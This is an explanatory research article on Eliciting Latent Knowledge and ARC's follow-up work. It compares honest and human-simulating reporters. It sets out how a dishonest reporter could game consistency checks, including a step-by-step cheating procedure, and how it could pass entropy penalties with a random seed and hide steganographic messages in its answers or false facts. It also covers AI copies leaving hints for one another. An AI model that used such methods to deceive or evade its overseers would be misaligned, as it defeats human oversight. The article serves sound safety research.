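Suppose the predictor and the human both treat tampering and a successful defence as independent. The diamond looks safe if at least one of them happens. The exact probability that it looks safe is 1 − 0.51 × 0.99 = 49.51% for the predictor and 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99% for the human.

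The direct translator reports the predictor's own probabilities, so it gives 49% for tampering, 1% for a successful defence, and 0.49 × 0.01 = 0.49% for both.

The human simulator takes only the frequency of each kind of video from the predictor, then explains each video as a human would. A human who sees a safe-looking diamond assigns tampering and defence a probability of 0.01 / 0.0199 each, or about 50%, and assigns both together a probability of 0.0001 / 0.0199, or about 0.5%. The diamond looks safe in 49.51% of cases, and multiplying by this gives overall probabilities of about 25% for tampering, 25% for defence and 0.25% for both.

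| When X is present | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering and defence | 0.49% | 0.25% |
| Tampering only | 48.51% | 24.63% |
| Defence only | 0.51% | 24.63% |
| Neither | 50.49% | 50.49% |
| Probability of both if the two were independent | 0.49% | 6.19% |
| Correlation | 0 | −0.32 |

Christiano and colleagues give 0.5% as the simulator's probability of both, but that is the human's probability of both given that the diamond looks safe. Multiplying it by the roughly 50% chance that the diamond looks safe gives about 0.25%. The error does not affect their conclusion, because either figure is far below the 6% that independence would give.

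The correlation is the gap between the probability of both and the product of the separate probabilities, divided by a term that keeps the result between −1 and 1. Since the simulator gives both events the same probability, about 0.249, the calculation is

(0.0025 − 0.249 × 0.249) / (0.249 × 0.751) ≈ −0.32

The negative correlation arises because either event alone explains the video. Once a human supposes that the vault tampered with the camera, they have no reason to suppose that it also stopped the robber, and vice versa. In the world as the human imagines it, videos of a safe diamond are rare enough that the two events remain independent overall. With X present, such videos are about 25 times as common as the human expects. The simulator's answer for each one is "one or the other, almost never both", so the two events appear negatively correlated across its answers.

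### Which sign to penalize

The simulator does not always produce a negative correlation. If the human treats the two events as independent, and either one is enough to make the diamond look safe, then

simulator's probability of both = (its probability of tampering) × (its probability of defence) × (human's probability that the diamond looks safe) / (predictor's probability that it looks safe)

When X is present, the last two terms give 1.99 / 49.51, or about 0.04, which reduces 6.19% to 0.25%. For another property of the actions, the predictor might give the diamond only a 1% chance of looking safe, while the human still expects 1.99%. The ratio is then about 2, so the simulator reports both events together about twice as often as it would if they were independent, and its correlation is positive.

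The designers must therefore find out whether the human's estimate is too high or too low. They ask the reporter four yes-or-no questions about each input: whether X is present, whether the vault tampered, whether the diamond is safe, and whether it looks safe. They count how often each of the 16 possible sets of answers occurs, which gives the predictor's probability that the diamond looks safe when X is present. Either reporter works for this, because the answer is visible in the predicted video. If the predictor's probability is higher than the human's, they penalize negative correlations between tampering and safety, and if it is lower, they penalize positive ones.

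The two events might not be independent, since the vault may only have the resources for one of them. If the predictor and the human both account for this, the translator reports tampering 49% of the time, defence 1% of the time and never both, which is a correlation of about −0.10. The simulator reports each 25% of the time and never both, a correlation of about −0.33. Christiano and colleagues expect the simulator to show the larger negative correlation whenever the diamond looks safe more often than the human predicts. The penalty should therefore grow with the size of the correlation, because penalizing every negative correlation equally would not separate the two reporters.

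It takes few examples to see the difference. In 100 inputs with X, the simulator would report tampering about 25 times and a successful defence about 25 times, but would probably never report both. If the two reports were independent, both would appear about 6 times. Finding inputs with X is harder. Tampering happens in 1% of all inputs but in 49% of those with X, so X can be present in at most about 2% of inputs. Collecting 100 of them by random sampling would take about 5,000 runs of the predictor, and many more if X were rarer, so Christiano and colleagues expect to need a more efficient way to sample situations that meet a given condition.

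### What should count as consistent

Christiano and colleagues define consistency only loosely. Roughly, a reporter is consistent if its answers match conditional probabilities that a human knows, at least approximately and on average over some kinds of inputs. For example, people know that objects tend to stay where they are, so a block that is in a certain place now will probably be there a moment later. A human could also judge whether all of a reporter's answers make sense together.

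The obvious way to score a match, by the distance between the reporter's probabilities and the human's, favours the simulator in the example with X. The human gives tampering and defence 1% each. The translator's probabilities differ from the human's by 48 percentage points for tampering and 0 for defence, while the simulator's differ by about 24 points for each. If the score is the sum of the squared differences, where lower is better, the translator gets 2,304 and the simulator about 1,152. The translator does worse because it is right about X and the human is wrong. The simulator will often have this advantage, because it builds its account of hidden events from the human's beliefs.

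The correlation check avoids the problem by relying on the human's correct belief that tampering and defence have little to do with each other, and not on their mistaken estimate of how common tampering is. Christiano and colleagues mention several loose beliefs of this kind. A human may think that one event makes another more likely, that a conditional probability is between 0.2 and 0.6, or that two events are nearly independent once a third is known. Such beliefs leave room for error, but if they are too loose, every reporter passes.

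Nobody can be sure in advance which of the human's beliefs are correct, and a consistency check based on a false belief penalizes honest answers. Ideally, the direct translator would get the lowest possible penalty. Christiano and colleagues think this is hard to achieve because people make systematic errors, and a reporter that deliberately faked the expected relationships could look more consistent than an honest one. They have very little idea whether this problem makes the approach unworkable.

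Rules of logic and probability avoid the problem of human error. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) uses them to test the predictions of language models. Each check has a relation between questions, a condition the forecasts must meet, and a score that is zero exactly when they meet it. One check requires the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to about 1. Any correct forecaster would meet these conditions, whatever the world is like.

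But the human simulator meets them too. For each video, its answers come from a single probability distribution over the human's model, and averaging those distributions over many videos gives another valid distribution. The four probabilities in its column of the table above add up to 100%, just as the translator's do. To separate the two reporters, a check has to include some knowledge about how the world works, which the human can be wrong about.

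The correlation check works only on a group of inputs where the predictor and the human disagree about what the camera will show. If the check ignored X and used all the inputs at once, it would find nothing, provided the human shares the predictor's overall estimate that the diamond will look safe 1.99% of the time. The ratio in the formula would then be 1, and the simulator's two events would be independent. Ordinary beliefs also hold only for some inputs. Objects tend to stay put in an undisturbed room, but perhaps not when a powerful system is moving them around, and a check based on undisturbed rooms could penalize an honest reporter in such a case.

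Christiano and colleagues add that consistency may not be about probabilities at all. They left the definition loose because they did not think a better one would solve their main problem. Even if they had a simple check that the honest reporter passed perfectly on every distribution of inputs, they would not know how to turn it into an algorithm that finds that reporter. They would have been much more optimistic if human error and the choice of inputs had been the only obstacles. They planned to return to the definition once they had a promising method that depended on it, since it would then be easier to work out what the definition had to do.

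## How a careful human simulator passes consistency checks

A correlation check catches the human simulator because the simulator explains each video separately, without accounting for the pattern its answers form across videos. Once the training loss includes a consistency penalty, a dishonest reporter that accounts for this pattern has a lower loss than one that doesn't. Christiano and colleagues call the result the "look consistent game", in which the reporter gives whatever answers will pass the checks a human can apply.

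Their objection holds, and the penalty fails, if some dishonest way of answering passes the checks and takes less computation than answering honestly.

### Several stories fit the same checks

Christiano and colleagues suspect that some cheating strategy always exists. If none did, only honest answers would pass, and anyone could learn the truth about the vault just by looking for consistent answers. But several stories usually fit the evidence, and people choose between them partly for reasons other than consistency, such as a preference for simple models that have worked before.

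Suppose the diamond looks safe in half of the videos in which the vault repeatedly accesses a certain memory location. The access might corrupt the camera, or it might trigger a defence that stops the robber. Both explanations predict the same videos, and both fit the human's belief that tampering and defence have little to do with each other. A human who knows of no mechanism for either cannot choose between them by checking for consistency.

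Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any set of sentences in first-order logic (the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not") is true under some interpretation, provided it contains no contradiction, and logicians know how to construct such interpretations. A dishonest reporter could do something similar with the predictor. It would work out what the human would say, then search for a way of reading the predictor's nodes that makes this true. Each answer would come with a mapping from the predictor's nodes to human concepts, as a translator's would, but the reporter would have made up the mapping to suit the answer. The more nodes the predictor has, the more mappings there are to choose from.

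### The cheating procedure

For checks that look for correlations between hidden events, Christiano and colleagues sketch a reporter that works like this:

1. It runs the human simulator to get a probability distribution over the variables in the human's model.
2. It searches for triples of properties (X, Y, Z) such that X is true of the current input, and a human simulator's answers about inputs with X would show a strong correlation between Y and Z.
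3. It works out whether that correlation would be positive or negative. For this it needs to know whether the human overestimates or underestimates how often some observation occurs when X is present.
4. It changes its probabilities for Y and Z to push the correlation the other way, without changing its predictions about what the camera shows.
5. It repeats this for enough triples that the corrections lower its loss by more than the underlying simulation raises it.

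In the SmartVault, X could be the repeated memory access, Y tampering and Z a successful defence. The correlation that reveals a plain human simulator is then negative, because the simulator almost never answers "both".

To remove the correlation, the reporter has to answer "both" more often. Neither event happens in 50.5% of the inputs with X. If the two events are independent and equally common, with probability p, then

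(1 − p)² = 0.505, so p ≈ 0.289 and p² ≈ 0.084.

The reporter should therefore claim that both events happened in 8.4% of these inputs, which is about 17% of the ones where the diamond looks safe. It can divide the other 83% equally between tampering alone and defence alone. Any of the three would make the diamond look safe, so the reporter's claims still fit every video. It also doesn't need to change its answers on the labelled inputs, because those cover only the cases where humans are sure what happened.

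The corrected answers are less accurate than the ones they replace. The plain simulator tells the owner that the vault stopped the robber in about 50% of the safe-looking cases, and the corrected one in about 58%. According to the predictor, the true figure is 2%.

The cheating reporter can look more consistent than an honest one. The direct translator's answers have whatever correlation the predictor's model has, but the cheating reporter can choose its own. If the score keeps improving as the correlation moves away from the one expected of a human simulator, the cheating reporter could answer "both" for a quarter of the safe-looking videos. Its correlation would then be about +0.13, which would score better than the direct translator's correlation of zero. Penalizing any distance from the correlation that the human expects would not help, because a cheating reporter can fit its answers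 to the human's mistakes and an honest one cannot.

Christiano and colleagues describe the procedure as a rough sketch. To show that a particular method fails, someone would have to specify both the checks and the procedure precisely, then verify that the procedure achieves a low loss. One gap is that the procedure corrects one triple at a time, and correcting one might make another inconsistent. With thousands of overlapping triples, finding answers that satisfy every check at once could become a hard search problem.

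### What the cheating reporter has to compute

Most of the procedure depends only on the human's model, so the computation it needs is negligible if the predictor is large enough. Step 3 is the exception. If the reporter is wrong about the direction of the human's error, its correction makes the telltale correlation worse.

The reporter could find the direction by running the predictor on several inputs with X, but each run uses the whole predictor, and each triple would need new runs. In the example, a few inputs are enough. If the diamond looks safe half the time, the probability that it looks safe in at least two of five such inputs is 81%. If the human's estimate of 2% were right, that probability would be only 0.4%.

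Christiano and colleagues describe a shortcut the reporter could take if there were an intermediate model more accurate than the human's but far smaller than the predictor. Where the intermediate model disagrees with the human, the human is probably wrong, so the reporter can use it to find the direction of the human's errors without running the predictor. In their example, the human's model has size N, the intermediate model 2N, and the predictor 10^12 × N. If we assume that the computation needed to use a model is proportional to its size, we can illustrate the difference with some invented workloads.

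| Computation | Cost, in multiples of N |
|---|---|
| One use of the human's model | 1 |
| One use of the intermediate model | 2 |
| 1,000 uses of the intermediate model for each of 1,000 triples | 2 million |
| A translator that reads one in every thousand of the predictor's nodes | 1 billion |
| One run of the predictor | 1 trillion |

Even with a thousand triples to correct, the cheating reporter does about 500 times less work than this translator.

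The shortcut works only if the intermediate model disagrees with the human in the same places as the predictor does. If the memory access corrupts the camera through a physical effect that only the full predictor represents, a model of size 2N will make the same mistake as the human, and the reporter cannot use that model to determine which way to push. The designers could look for such cases during training, since the correlation check already compares the predictor's videos with the human's expectations. But the direction of the human's error is a single bit for each triple, so training on these checks might lead the reporter to store that bit in its parameters for the triples checked most often. To prevent this, the designers would have to draw their checks from a very large family.

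The more general argument, which also defeats penalties on computation time, is that playing the game well depends mostly on the human's model. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight" and think it quite possible that some consistency check would give the translator a large computational advantage. If they had to build a reporter at short notice, they would combine the strongest consistency checks they could find with inputs that are hard for a dishonest reporter but easy for one that knows what happened. Hard inputs alone are not enough, because if the footage shows an encrypted message and someone asks what it says, the translator may be no more able to answer than the simulator. They had no good method for producing either the checks or the inputs, and would have asked highly skilled labellers to devise them case by case.

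A penalty that almost works might still be useful. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible, though less than 50% likely, that better penalties would force a typical bad reporter to be able to translate, while using some shortcuts to answer faster. If the designers knew the shortcuts, they could search for a translator that does well alongside them, then keep only the translator.

Since nobody will know the shortcuts in advance, the designers would need imitative generalization, which searches for information that helps a human do a task well. The search would look for the information that most helped an AI-assisted human answer questions under the same penalties as the reporter. That information might include both the translator and the shortcuts. The person would then use it to give the best answers they could. It would have to be in a form people can use, and producing it might take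 more resources than letting a neural network learn the shortcuts directly.

### Provers who cannot communicate

The best case for consistency checks rests on comparing a reporter that does not know which other inputs its answers must fit to provers who cannot communicate. In a multi-prover interactive proof, the provers can agree on a strategy beforehand but cannot communicate once questioning starts, and the verifier chooses its questions at random. Honest provers can always convince the verifier of a true claim, and the verifier must reject a false claim at least two thirds of the time, whatever the provers do. MIP is the class of problems that have such proofs.

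Suppose the provers claim they can colour a map with three colours so that neighbouring regions always differ. The map has four regions that all border each other, so the claim is false. The verifier asks each prover for the colour of one region. Half the time it asks both about the same region and expects the same colour. Otherwise it asks about different regions and expects different colours. Neither prover knows what the verifier has asked the other, so each has to answer from a fixed colouring. Their best strategy is to share a colouring with one clash, which the verifier finds in one round out of 12 on average. They have about a 1.3% chance of getting through 50 rounds.

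A single prover would hear both questions and could always choose colours that pass. On such a small map, the verifier could catch it by asking about every region and remembering the answers. But if the map has 10^300 regions, the verifier can ask about only a tiny fraction of them, and the prover can invent colours as it goes. A human simulator that makes up a separate story for every video is in the same position as this prover.

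The verifier in a two-prover proof can handle enormous maps because it only has to name regions, and 300 digits are enough to name 10^300 of them. A single clash on such a map would be almost impossible to find, so the full method makes the provers encode their colouring redundantly, so that any cheating shows up in many places. The general result is the theorem MIP = NEXP, which complexity theorists proved around 1990. NEXP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. According to *Multi-Prover Interactive Proof Systems with Leakage* (2026), the verifier "checks exponentially large proofs" although it runs only in polynomial time. Christiano and colleagues add that two provers who cooperate without communicating are much more powerful than two who argue against each other.

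In the analogy, each input is like a separate prover, because the reporter answers questions about it without seeing the others. But the reporter uses the same parameters for every input, so it can apply the same rule to all of them. To pass the correlation check, it only needs a rule such as "when X is present and the diamond looks safe, answer 'both' 17% of the time". If it draws each answer at random according to this rule, the totals come out right without any coordination between inputs.

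The theorem also allows the provers to agree on a convention beforehand. This does not help them when the claim is false, because no correct colouring exists. But if a map can be coloured at all, it can be coloured in at least six ways, since exchanging the colours gives another valid colouring. The provers could agree on any of these and pass every test. The verifier would learn that a valid colouring exists, but not which colours someone had actually painted on a particular copy of the map. The owner of the diamond needs to know what is actually in the vault, which corresponds to the painted colours. If several consistent stories about the vault exist, a reporter can pick a false one and use it for every input.

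The theorem also places no limit on the provers' computing power, so it does not show that lying takes longer than telling the truth. The hope that lying does take longer comes from a related fact, that finding the provers' best joint strategy is extremely hard in general. That fact is about the hardest cases, so a particular family of checks may be much easier to pass, as the correlation check appears to be.

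Even the rule against communication may be hard to enforce. In the online discussion of the ELK report, a reader objected that a capable AI might realize the designers were checking it against copies of itself and leave hints in its environment for the other copies. One of the report's authors replied that this was an important family of counterexamples and that, in the worst case, it applied to every proposal in the report. ARC did not ask entrants in its prize contest to handle these counterexamples, and would have awarded $50,000 to a proposal with no other known counterexample.

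The reply also suggested some defences. Training could reward a copy for the probability it assigns to answers that match those of the other copies, instead of for its final score in the game. A copy would then get no direct reward for changing the others' answers. If the AI were deliberately searching for ways to communicate, the designers could try to elicit knowledge from the part that evaluates those plans. Otherwise, they would be working only against gradient descent, which is fairly weak.

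The author also considered homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer run a program on data it cannot read. If this increased the computation required by only about 1,000%, it would be practical for the designers to train the reporter entirely on encrypted examples, and they might then be able to defend against any adversary. The author would not have bet on this without much more thought.

### Asking why a reporter is consistent

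In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were most excited about an approach that would judge a reporter by why its answers are consistent. For example, people expect that a diamond in the room after 10 minutes will probably still be there after 11. A good predictor must have some internal structure that corresponds to this expectation, and the direct translator is consistent because it exposes that structure. The human simulator is consistent because it searches for explanations that match the human's expectations, and because the videos have the patterns that people expect. If a dishonest reporter passes the checks in some clever way, its consistency will often come from its own reasoning about what the checks reward, not from the predictor.

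A reason here is roughly a way of verifying that the model is probably consistent. The least informative reason is "just because", which means running the whole computation on many inputs and checking that the answers fit. A better reason may be much shorter. If one neuron stands for "diamond in the room at 10 minutes", another for "diamond in the room at 11 minutes", and a large weight connects them, that weight explains most of the relationship. The explanation may also need to include how active each neuron usually is, and someone would have to verify that too.

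Christiano and colleagues admit that the idea is vague. A reason might be a chain of local relationships that add up to a larger one, as when matching the steps of two programs shows that they compute the same function. It might concern which parts of the computation are independent given the values of other parts. Or it might involve relationships that hold for all inputs, not just typical ones, though very few useful ones seem to.

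If the designers could define what counts as a reason for a reporter's consistency, they could train each reporter together with such a reason and prefer the pairs with simpler reasons. The translator's consistency should follow quickly from local facts about the predictor. The simulator's consistency takes longer to explain, because one has to show why the predicted videos have the patterns they do and then why human inference on those videos gives consistent answers. The designers could also prefer reasons that refer to the predictor over reasons that refer to the reporter, but nobody knows how to define this preference.

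Christiano and colleagues also suggest a more principled test. Let H be the hypothesis that the predictor and the human are reasoning about the same world and that the reporter correctly matches their concepts. Given a reason why the reporter is consistent, the designers would estimate how many times more likely they would be to find that reason if H were true than if the reporter were random. They would accept the reporter if this ratio outweighed the initial improbability of H.

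Suppose H starts with a probability of one in a trillion, and a random reporter has a 50% chance of meeting each of the human's expectations. If a reporter meets 40 independent expectations, the likelihood ratio is 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, which makes H slightly more likely than not. The human simulator may also meet all 40, but its success is no evidence for H, because it adjusts its answers until the expectations hold, and any reporter that did this would meet them whatever the predictor contained.

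### ARC's search for explanations

Since then, researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) have worked mostly on what an explanation of a neural network is and how to find one. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to the ELK report, returns to the vault example and the problem of distinguishing a diamond that will stay from one that will only appear to stay. In mechanistic anomaly detection, the designers explain why the predictor forecasts an intact diamond in ordinary cases, then flag any input where the same forecast has a different cause. They would not need a reporter to answer questions about the diamond.

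Early experiments have tested this idea, though not with the kind of explanations ARC wants. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested detectors on language models that behave unusually in certain situations. Some detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. The researchers concluded that such methods might be useful in low-stakes settings but probably need to improve before anyone relies on them in high-stakes ones.

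The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) theoretical work starts from the **presumption of independence**, which means treating quantities as unrelated until there is an argument that they are related. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview by one of its researchers, illustrates this with the question of how many numbers below 2^30 have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone tests 100 numbers and finds that 60 of them do. Sampling would put the overall share at 60%. Under the presumption of independence, each untested number is still equally likely to have an even or odd number of prime factors, so the 100 results move the estimate only about one hundred-millionth above one half.

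ARC calls an estimate **mechanistic** if it never assumes that untested cases resemble tested ones. A consistency penalty that counts the reporter's answers makes this assumption, and a dishonest reporter could pass every check that people ran and still fail others. A mechanistic estimate can also be badly wrong, because the presumption of independence may be false. ARC holds that whenever this happens, some further argument explains the failure, and the estimator could use it.

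The main result so far from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple network with random parameters more efficiently than sampling does. ARC conjectures that for any type of network and any level of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling on random networks of that type. In *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of ARC describes how the team moved to this question after testing ways to estimate the probability of rare outputs, where methods that look inside the model beat simple sampling. An ARC researcher who first worked there in 2022 wrote that its conceptual and theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest they had seen.

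Trained networks are much harder because training gives them structure that the presumption of independence misses. ARC would have to identify that structure and supply it to the estimator, but according to the overview, ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind. It may also be possible to scramble a network's parameters so that nobody could learn anything from them except the network's outputs. ARC therefore plans to watch the network during training and record each structure as it forms.

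A network trained on real data also depends on facts that nobody can work out from its parameters, such as how often people ask for help with homework. ARC accepts estimating these by sampling. Gradient descent has shaped the model to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, but nothing has shaped the outside world that way.

The part of the agenda closest to the original proposal has made the least progress. According to the overview, nobody has turned the idea of a model that does well "for the right reasons" into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. The overview's author cannot explain how mechanistic anomaly detection would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, and work on the topic has mostly been set aside.

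In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, who returned to ARC as its executive director, writes that he still believes explanations would help people define training losses in terms of what causes a model's regular behaviour. He has spent little time on this recently because he expects the main obstacle to be finding explanations at all. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. As an example, he notes that anyone can measure how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated maths problems, but nobody can predict the rate by analysing how the model works.

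Christiano thinks ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

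## Rewarding the right response when the predictor's state changes

A dishonest reporter can pass consistency checks by working out what people expect to see. The designers could instead test how its answers change with the predictor's latent state. An honest reporter's answers should change whenever the facts in question change, even if the video stays the same, and should change only a little when the world changes only a little. The human simulator seems to fail both tests because its answers depend only on the video. Several entrants in the Alignment Research Center's 2022 contest based a regularizer on one of these tests.

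### Answers that vary while the video stays the same

Only the direct translator answers differently for a safe diamond and a stolen one when the footage is identical. The Alignment Research Center describes a family of contest entries that would therefore reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict, or whose answers change when the latent state changes.

Entropy measures in bits how hard an answer is to predict. An answer that is always the same has an entropy of 0, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. One version of the regularizer would be

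penalty = −(average entropy of the reporter's answers, given the video)

The counterexample is a reporter that runs the human's inference to find the stories that could explain the video. It then picks one at random, with the probability a human would give it, using the latent state as the random seed. For example, it might add up the last digits of a thousand activations and choose one story if the total is even and another if it is odd. Its answers then depend on the latent state but not on what that state represents.

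The earlier example, in which the vault repeatedly accesses one memory location, shows how well this scores. When the access happens and the diamond looks safe, the predictor gives a 98% probability that the vault only tampered with the sensors. A human would consider tampering and stopping the robber about equally likely. If the predictor knows what happened in each case, the reporters choose between these two explanations as follows.

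| Reporter | Tampering only | Defence only | Both | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator that always picks the same story | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 bits |
| Direct translator | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.16 bits |
| Random-seed reporter | 49.7% | 49.7% | 0.5% | 1.04 bits |

The translator gets a higher reward than the plain simulator, but the random-seed reporter gets more than six times as much as the translator. It also answers the training questions correctly, because in the cases that humans can label, one story has nearly all the probability and the seed hardly matters.

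A penalty on size or computation time doesn't help either. If translation takes far more computation than simulating a human, a human simulator that also reads a few activations is still far simpler and faster than a translator. The Alignment Research Center had already listed this possibility, so the best entries of this kind received $1,000 honorable mentions rather than prizes. Its call for entries also described a general strategy for the breaker, which is to consider a model that outputs whatever minimizes the builder's proposed loss. Here, that model gives unpredictable answers, and the loss doesn't favor true ones.

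### Answers that a second AI can use

The random-seed reporter's answers contain scrambled information about the latent state. The direct translator's answers are much easier to use. If the direct translator reports that a robber has the diamond, anyone who understands the answer can infer many other things about the room. The most popular repair was to reward the reporter when its answers help a second AI. The Alignment Research Center listed 16 prizewinning entries of this kind, more than any other kind.

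Usually, the second AI's task was to guess the predictor's activations:

1. The reporter reads the latent state h and answers a set of questions.
2. The second AI reads the questions and answers, but not h, and produces a guess g(answers).
3. Training adjusts the second AI to improve its guesses, and it rewards the reporter when the guesses are good.

The penalty on the reporter could be the average squared distance between the guess and the truth:

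penalty = average of ‖h − g(answers)‖²

If the second AI also sees the video, the reporter gains nothing by merely describing what the video shows. Some entrants would have given the second AI only a few answers, while others would have let it question the reporter until it had a nearly complete picture of the world as humans understand it. The task could also be to predict future observations, tamper with the sensors, or defend them.

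The proposal is most plausible when the second AI has limited computing power. Suppose the seed is a scrambled function of 300 on-or-off activations. The second AI could in principle recover information about the activations by trying all 2^300 combinations, but no computer could do this. The random-seed reporter would get almost no reward, while the translator's plain statements would help the second AI immediately.

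The helper has to be an AI rather than a person. A human simulator would help a person predict future video, because its account always fits how the person thinks the world works and already reflects the predicted video. A translator's true account might be less useful to someone who does not understand how the tampering works. The simulator would need some extra computation to match future video, but ARC thinks that exploiting this difference leads back to an earlier problem, in which the predictor may be able to predict that tampering will fool the human before it has worked out what really happened.

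Another contest idea is to let the predictor delegate part of its work. The reporter would translate the predictor's state into the human's model, a second AI would do inference there, and the reporter would translate the result back for the predictor to use. A human simulator would be useless for this because it would have to do all the second AI's work just to describe the situation. But a reporter could describe an invented world containing a computer that runs a calculation the predictor needs. The second AI would have to do the calculation to work out what happens next in that world, so the predictor would get useful work from a description almost unrelated to reality.

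### Messages hidden in the answers

A reporter can also help the second AI guess activations by hiding messages in its answers (steganography). If there are ten ways to phrase "the diamond is on the pedestal", the choice of phrase can carry log2(10) ≈ 3.3 bits without changing the meaning. A hundred such answers could carry about 330 bits.

The reporter can also hide messages in answers to questions the human cannot answer. In the memory-access example, the honest answer to "Did the vault tamper with the sensors?" is "yes" in 99% of the safe-looking cases, so it carries only about 0.08 bits. A reporter that answers "yes" whenever some unrelated activation is positive could send up to 1 bit, about 12 times as much. An honest answer carries a full bit only if "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be true.

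Unlike the scrambled seed, such a message is easy to read. The reporter and the second AI train together, so they can settle on any convention. The Alignment Research Center thought channels like these would almost always be available, so it gave only honorable mentions to entries they defeated.

Entrants had several ways to block the messages. The designers could rewrite every answer in a standard form to remove its original phrasing, ask only questions with a few possible answers, or add consistency checks.

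Suppose there are 20 yes-or-no questions that the human can't settle. If every combination of answers were acceptable, the reporter could choose from about a million and use its answers to send a 20-bit message. But the answers have to be consistent with each other. For example, a diamond in the robber's bag cannot also be on the pedestal, and someone or something must have put up a fake screen. If only eight combinations are consistent, the reporter can send 3 bits. With many more questions, there may still be plenty of consistent combinations, but finding one that carries the intended message could be very hard. The hope is that this would take more computation than answering honestly.

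A reporter could get around these checks by hiding its message in its choice of a whole story. Like the random-seed reporter, it would start with the probabilities a human would give to each story behind the video. If two stories are equally likely, it could pick tampering when the next bit of the message is 0 and a successful defence when it is 1. Any single story would look like an ordinary random choice, and all its details would fit together. But the seed would now be information useful to the second AI, which could read it from the story.

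ARC accepts that this might not be feasible. If thousands of facts depend on one another, choosing a suitable story and decoding it could both require an enormous search. But the counterexample only needs some situations where both are easy, such as when some facts are unconnected to anything else. ARC's example is what is happening on the dark side of the moon. If the designers asked whether there is a rock at each of a thousand places there, the reporter could answer almost as it liked and send close to a thousand bits.

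Avoiding irrelevant questions would fix that extreme case. However, when a camera may have been compromised, many relevant facts are also free to vary, such as where the diamond went and who moved it. Whether any tampering took place is also free to vary, so a reporter could choose its answer to the owner's most important question according to the message it needed to send. ARC regarded this as a substantial new assumption about how unfavorable the world might be, so it gave prizes to the proposals that only this counterexample could defeat.

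### Language models that describe activations

Researchers have since built something very close to the proposal. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used two models derived from the language model they wanted to study. One, the verbalizer, reads an activation and writes a short description of it in English. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recover the activation. In the terms of the earlier proposal, the verbalizer is the reporter, the reconstructor is the second AI, and training reduces

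loss = average of ‖h − reconstructor(description)‖²

The two important differences are that no human labels the descriptions and that the reconstructor is a copy of about two thirds of the original model, so it isn't the weak helper contest entrants had in mind.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries written by another AI, so that the descriptions would start out as readable English. After this stage, the reconstructions captured 30 to 40% of the variation in the activations, and further training raised this to between 60 and 80%. In some early runs without the summaries, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. The researchers also penalized the verbalizer for moving away from its initial writing style.

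To look for hidden messages, they rewrote the descriptions without changing the meaning and measured how much worse the reconstructions became. Paraphrasing, shuffling the bullet points and translating into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, and the effect did not grow during training. They saw little evidence of steganography, though they think enough training would probably produce it eventually.

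These tests can catch a code that depends on wording or order. They would miss a message encoded in the choice of a false fact, because a paraphrase or translation would keep the fact. The verbalizers made false claims at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat throughout training. For example, a description of a text about Korean historical records named a specific source that the text did not mention. Removing a true claim from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

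In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained small verbalizer and reconstructor pairs on text made by filling in fixed story and marketplace templates, so the truth was known exactly. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer made false statements that the reconstructor relied on as a code. When he swapped in an independent reconstructor, reliance on these statements fell from between 53% and 89% to between 8% and 23%, while reliance on true claims survived, so the code was private to the original pair.

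In one run, the code used a blank whose value the model had not yet read, so the activation could not contain the right answer. The verbalizer filled in the blank anyway, and the reconstructor used the answer as a signal. This is a small working instance of the dark-side-of-the-moon counterexample.

Dingeto also tested a publicly released verbalizer for a larger model. Replacing a specific claim with a false one made the reconstruction noticeably worse for only about 2% of claims, which he calls a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. The descriptions seemed to do well by conveying the general subject of the text, and many of the specific facts were apparently missing from the activation. Directly rewarding the verbalizer for claims that matter to the reconstruction raised its score, but a separate audit found no improvement in the claims.

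The codes disappeared in the synthetic tests when Dingeto trained the original model to keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations. This training requires the correct values of those facts, which nobody can supply for an undetectable theft.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the general objection that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. The second AI's success shows only that it could work out which activation the reporter had seen.

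Other results suggest that reconstruction does bring out some knowledge. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked a small language model to identify a blog author's age group, the period of a piece of prose and an essay writer's native language, wording each question in 32 ways. For almost every wording, the model answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. The activations evidently held information that the model did not use when it answered directly.

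All of their scores improved during the first 100 training steps, but scores for historical period and for the methods behind mathematical answers then declined, even though the reconstructions kept getting better. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that descriptions may leave out facts useful to a human if other facts help more with reconstruction. In the extreme case, the verbalizer could repeat the text that produced the activation, which would be like a reporter describing the video.

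They also added a short final stage in which an AI judge rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. This made the checkable claims much more accurate, but when they used it throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The judge can only score claims it can verify from the text, so a familiar gap remains.

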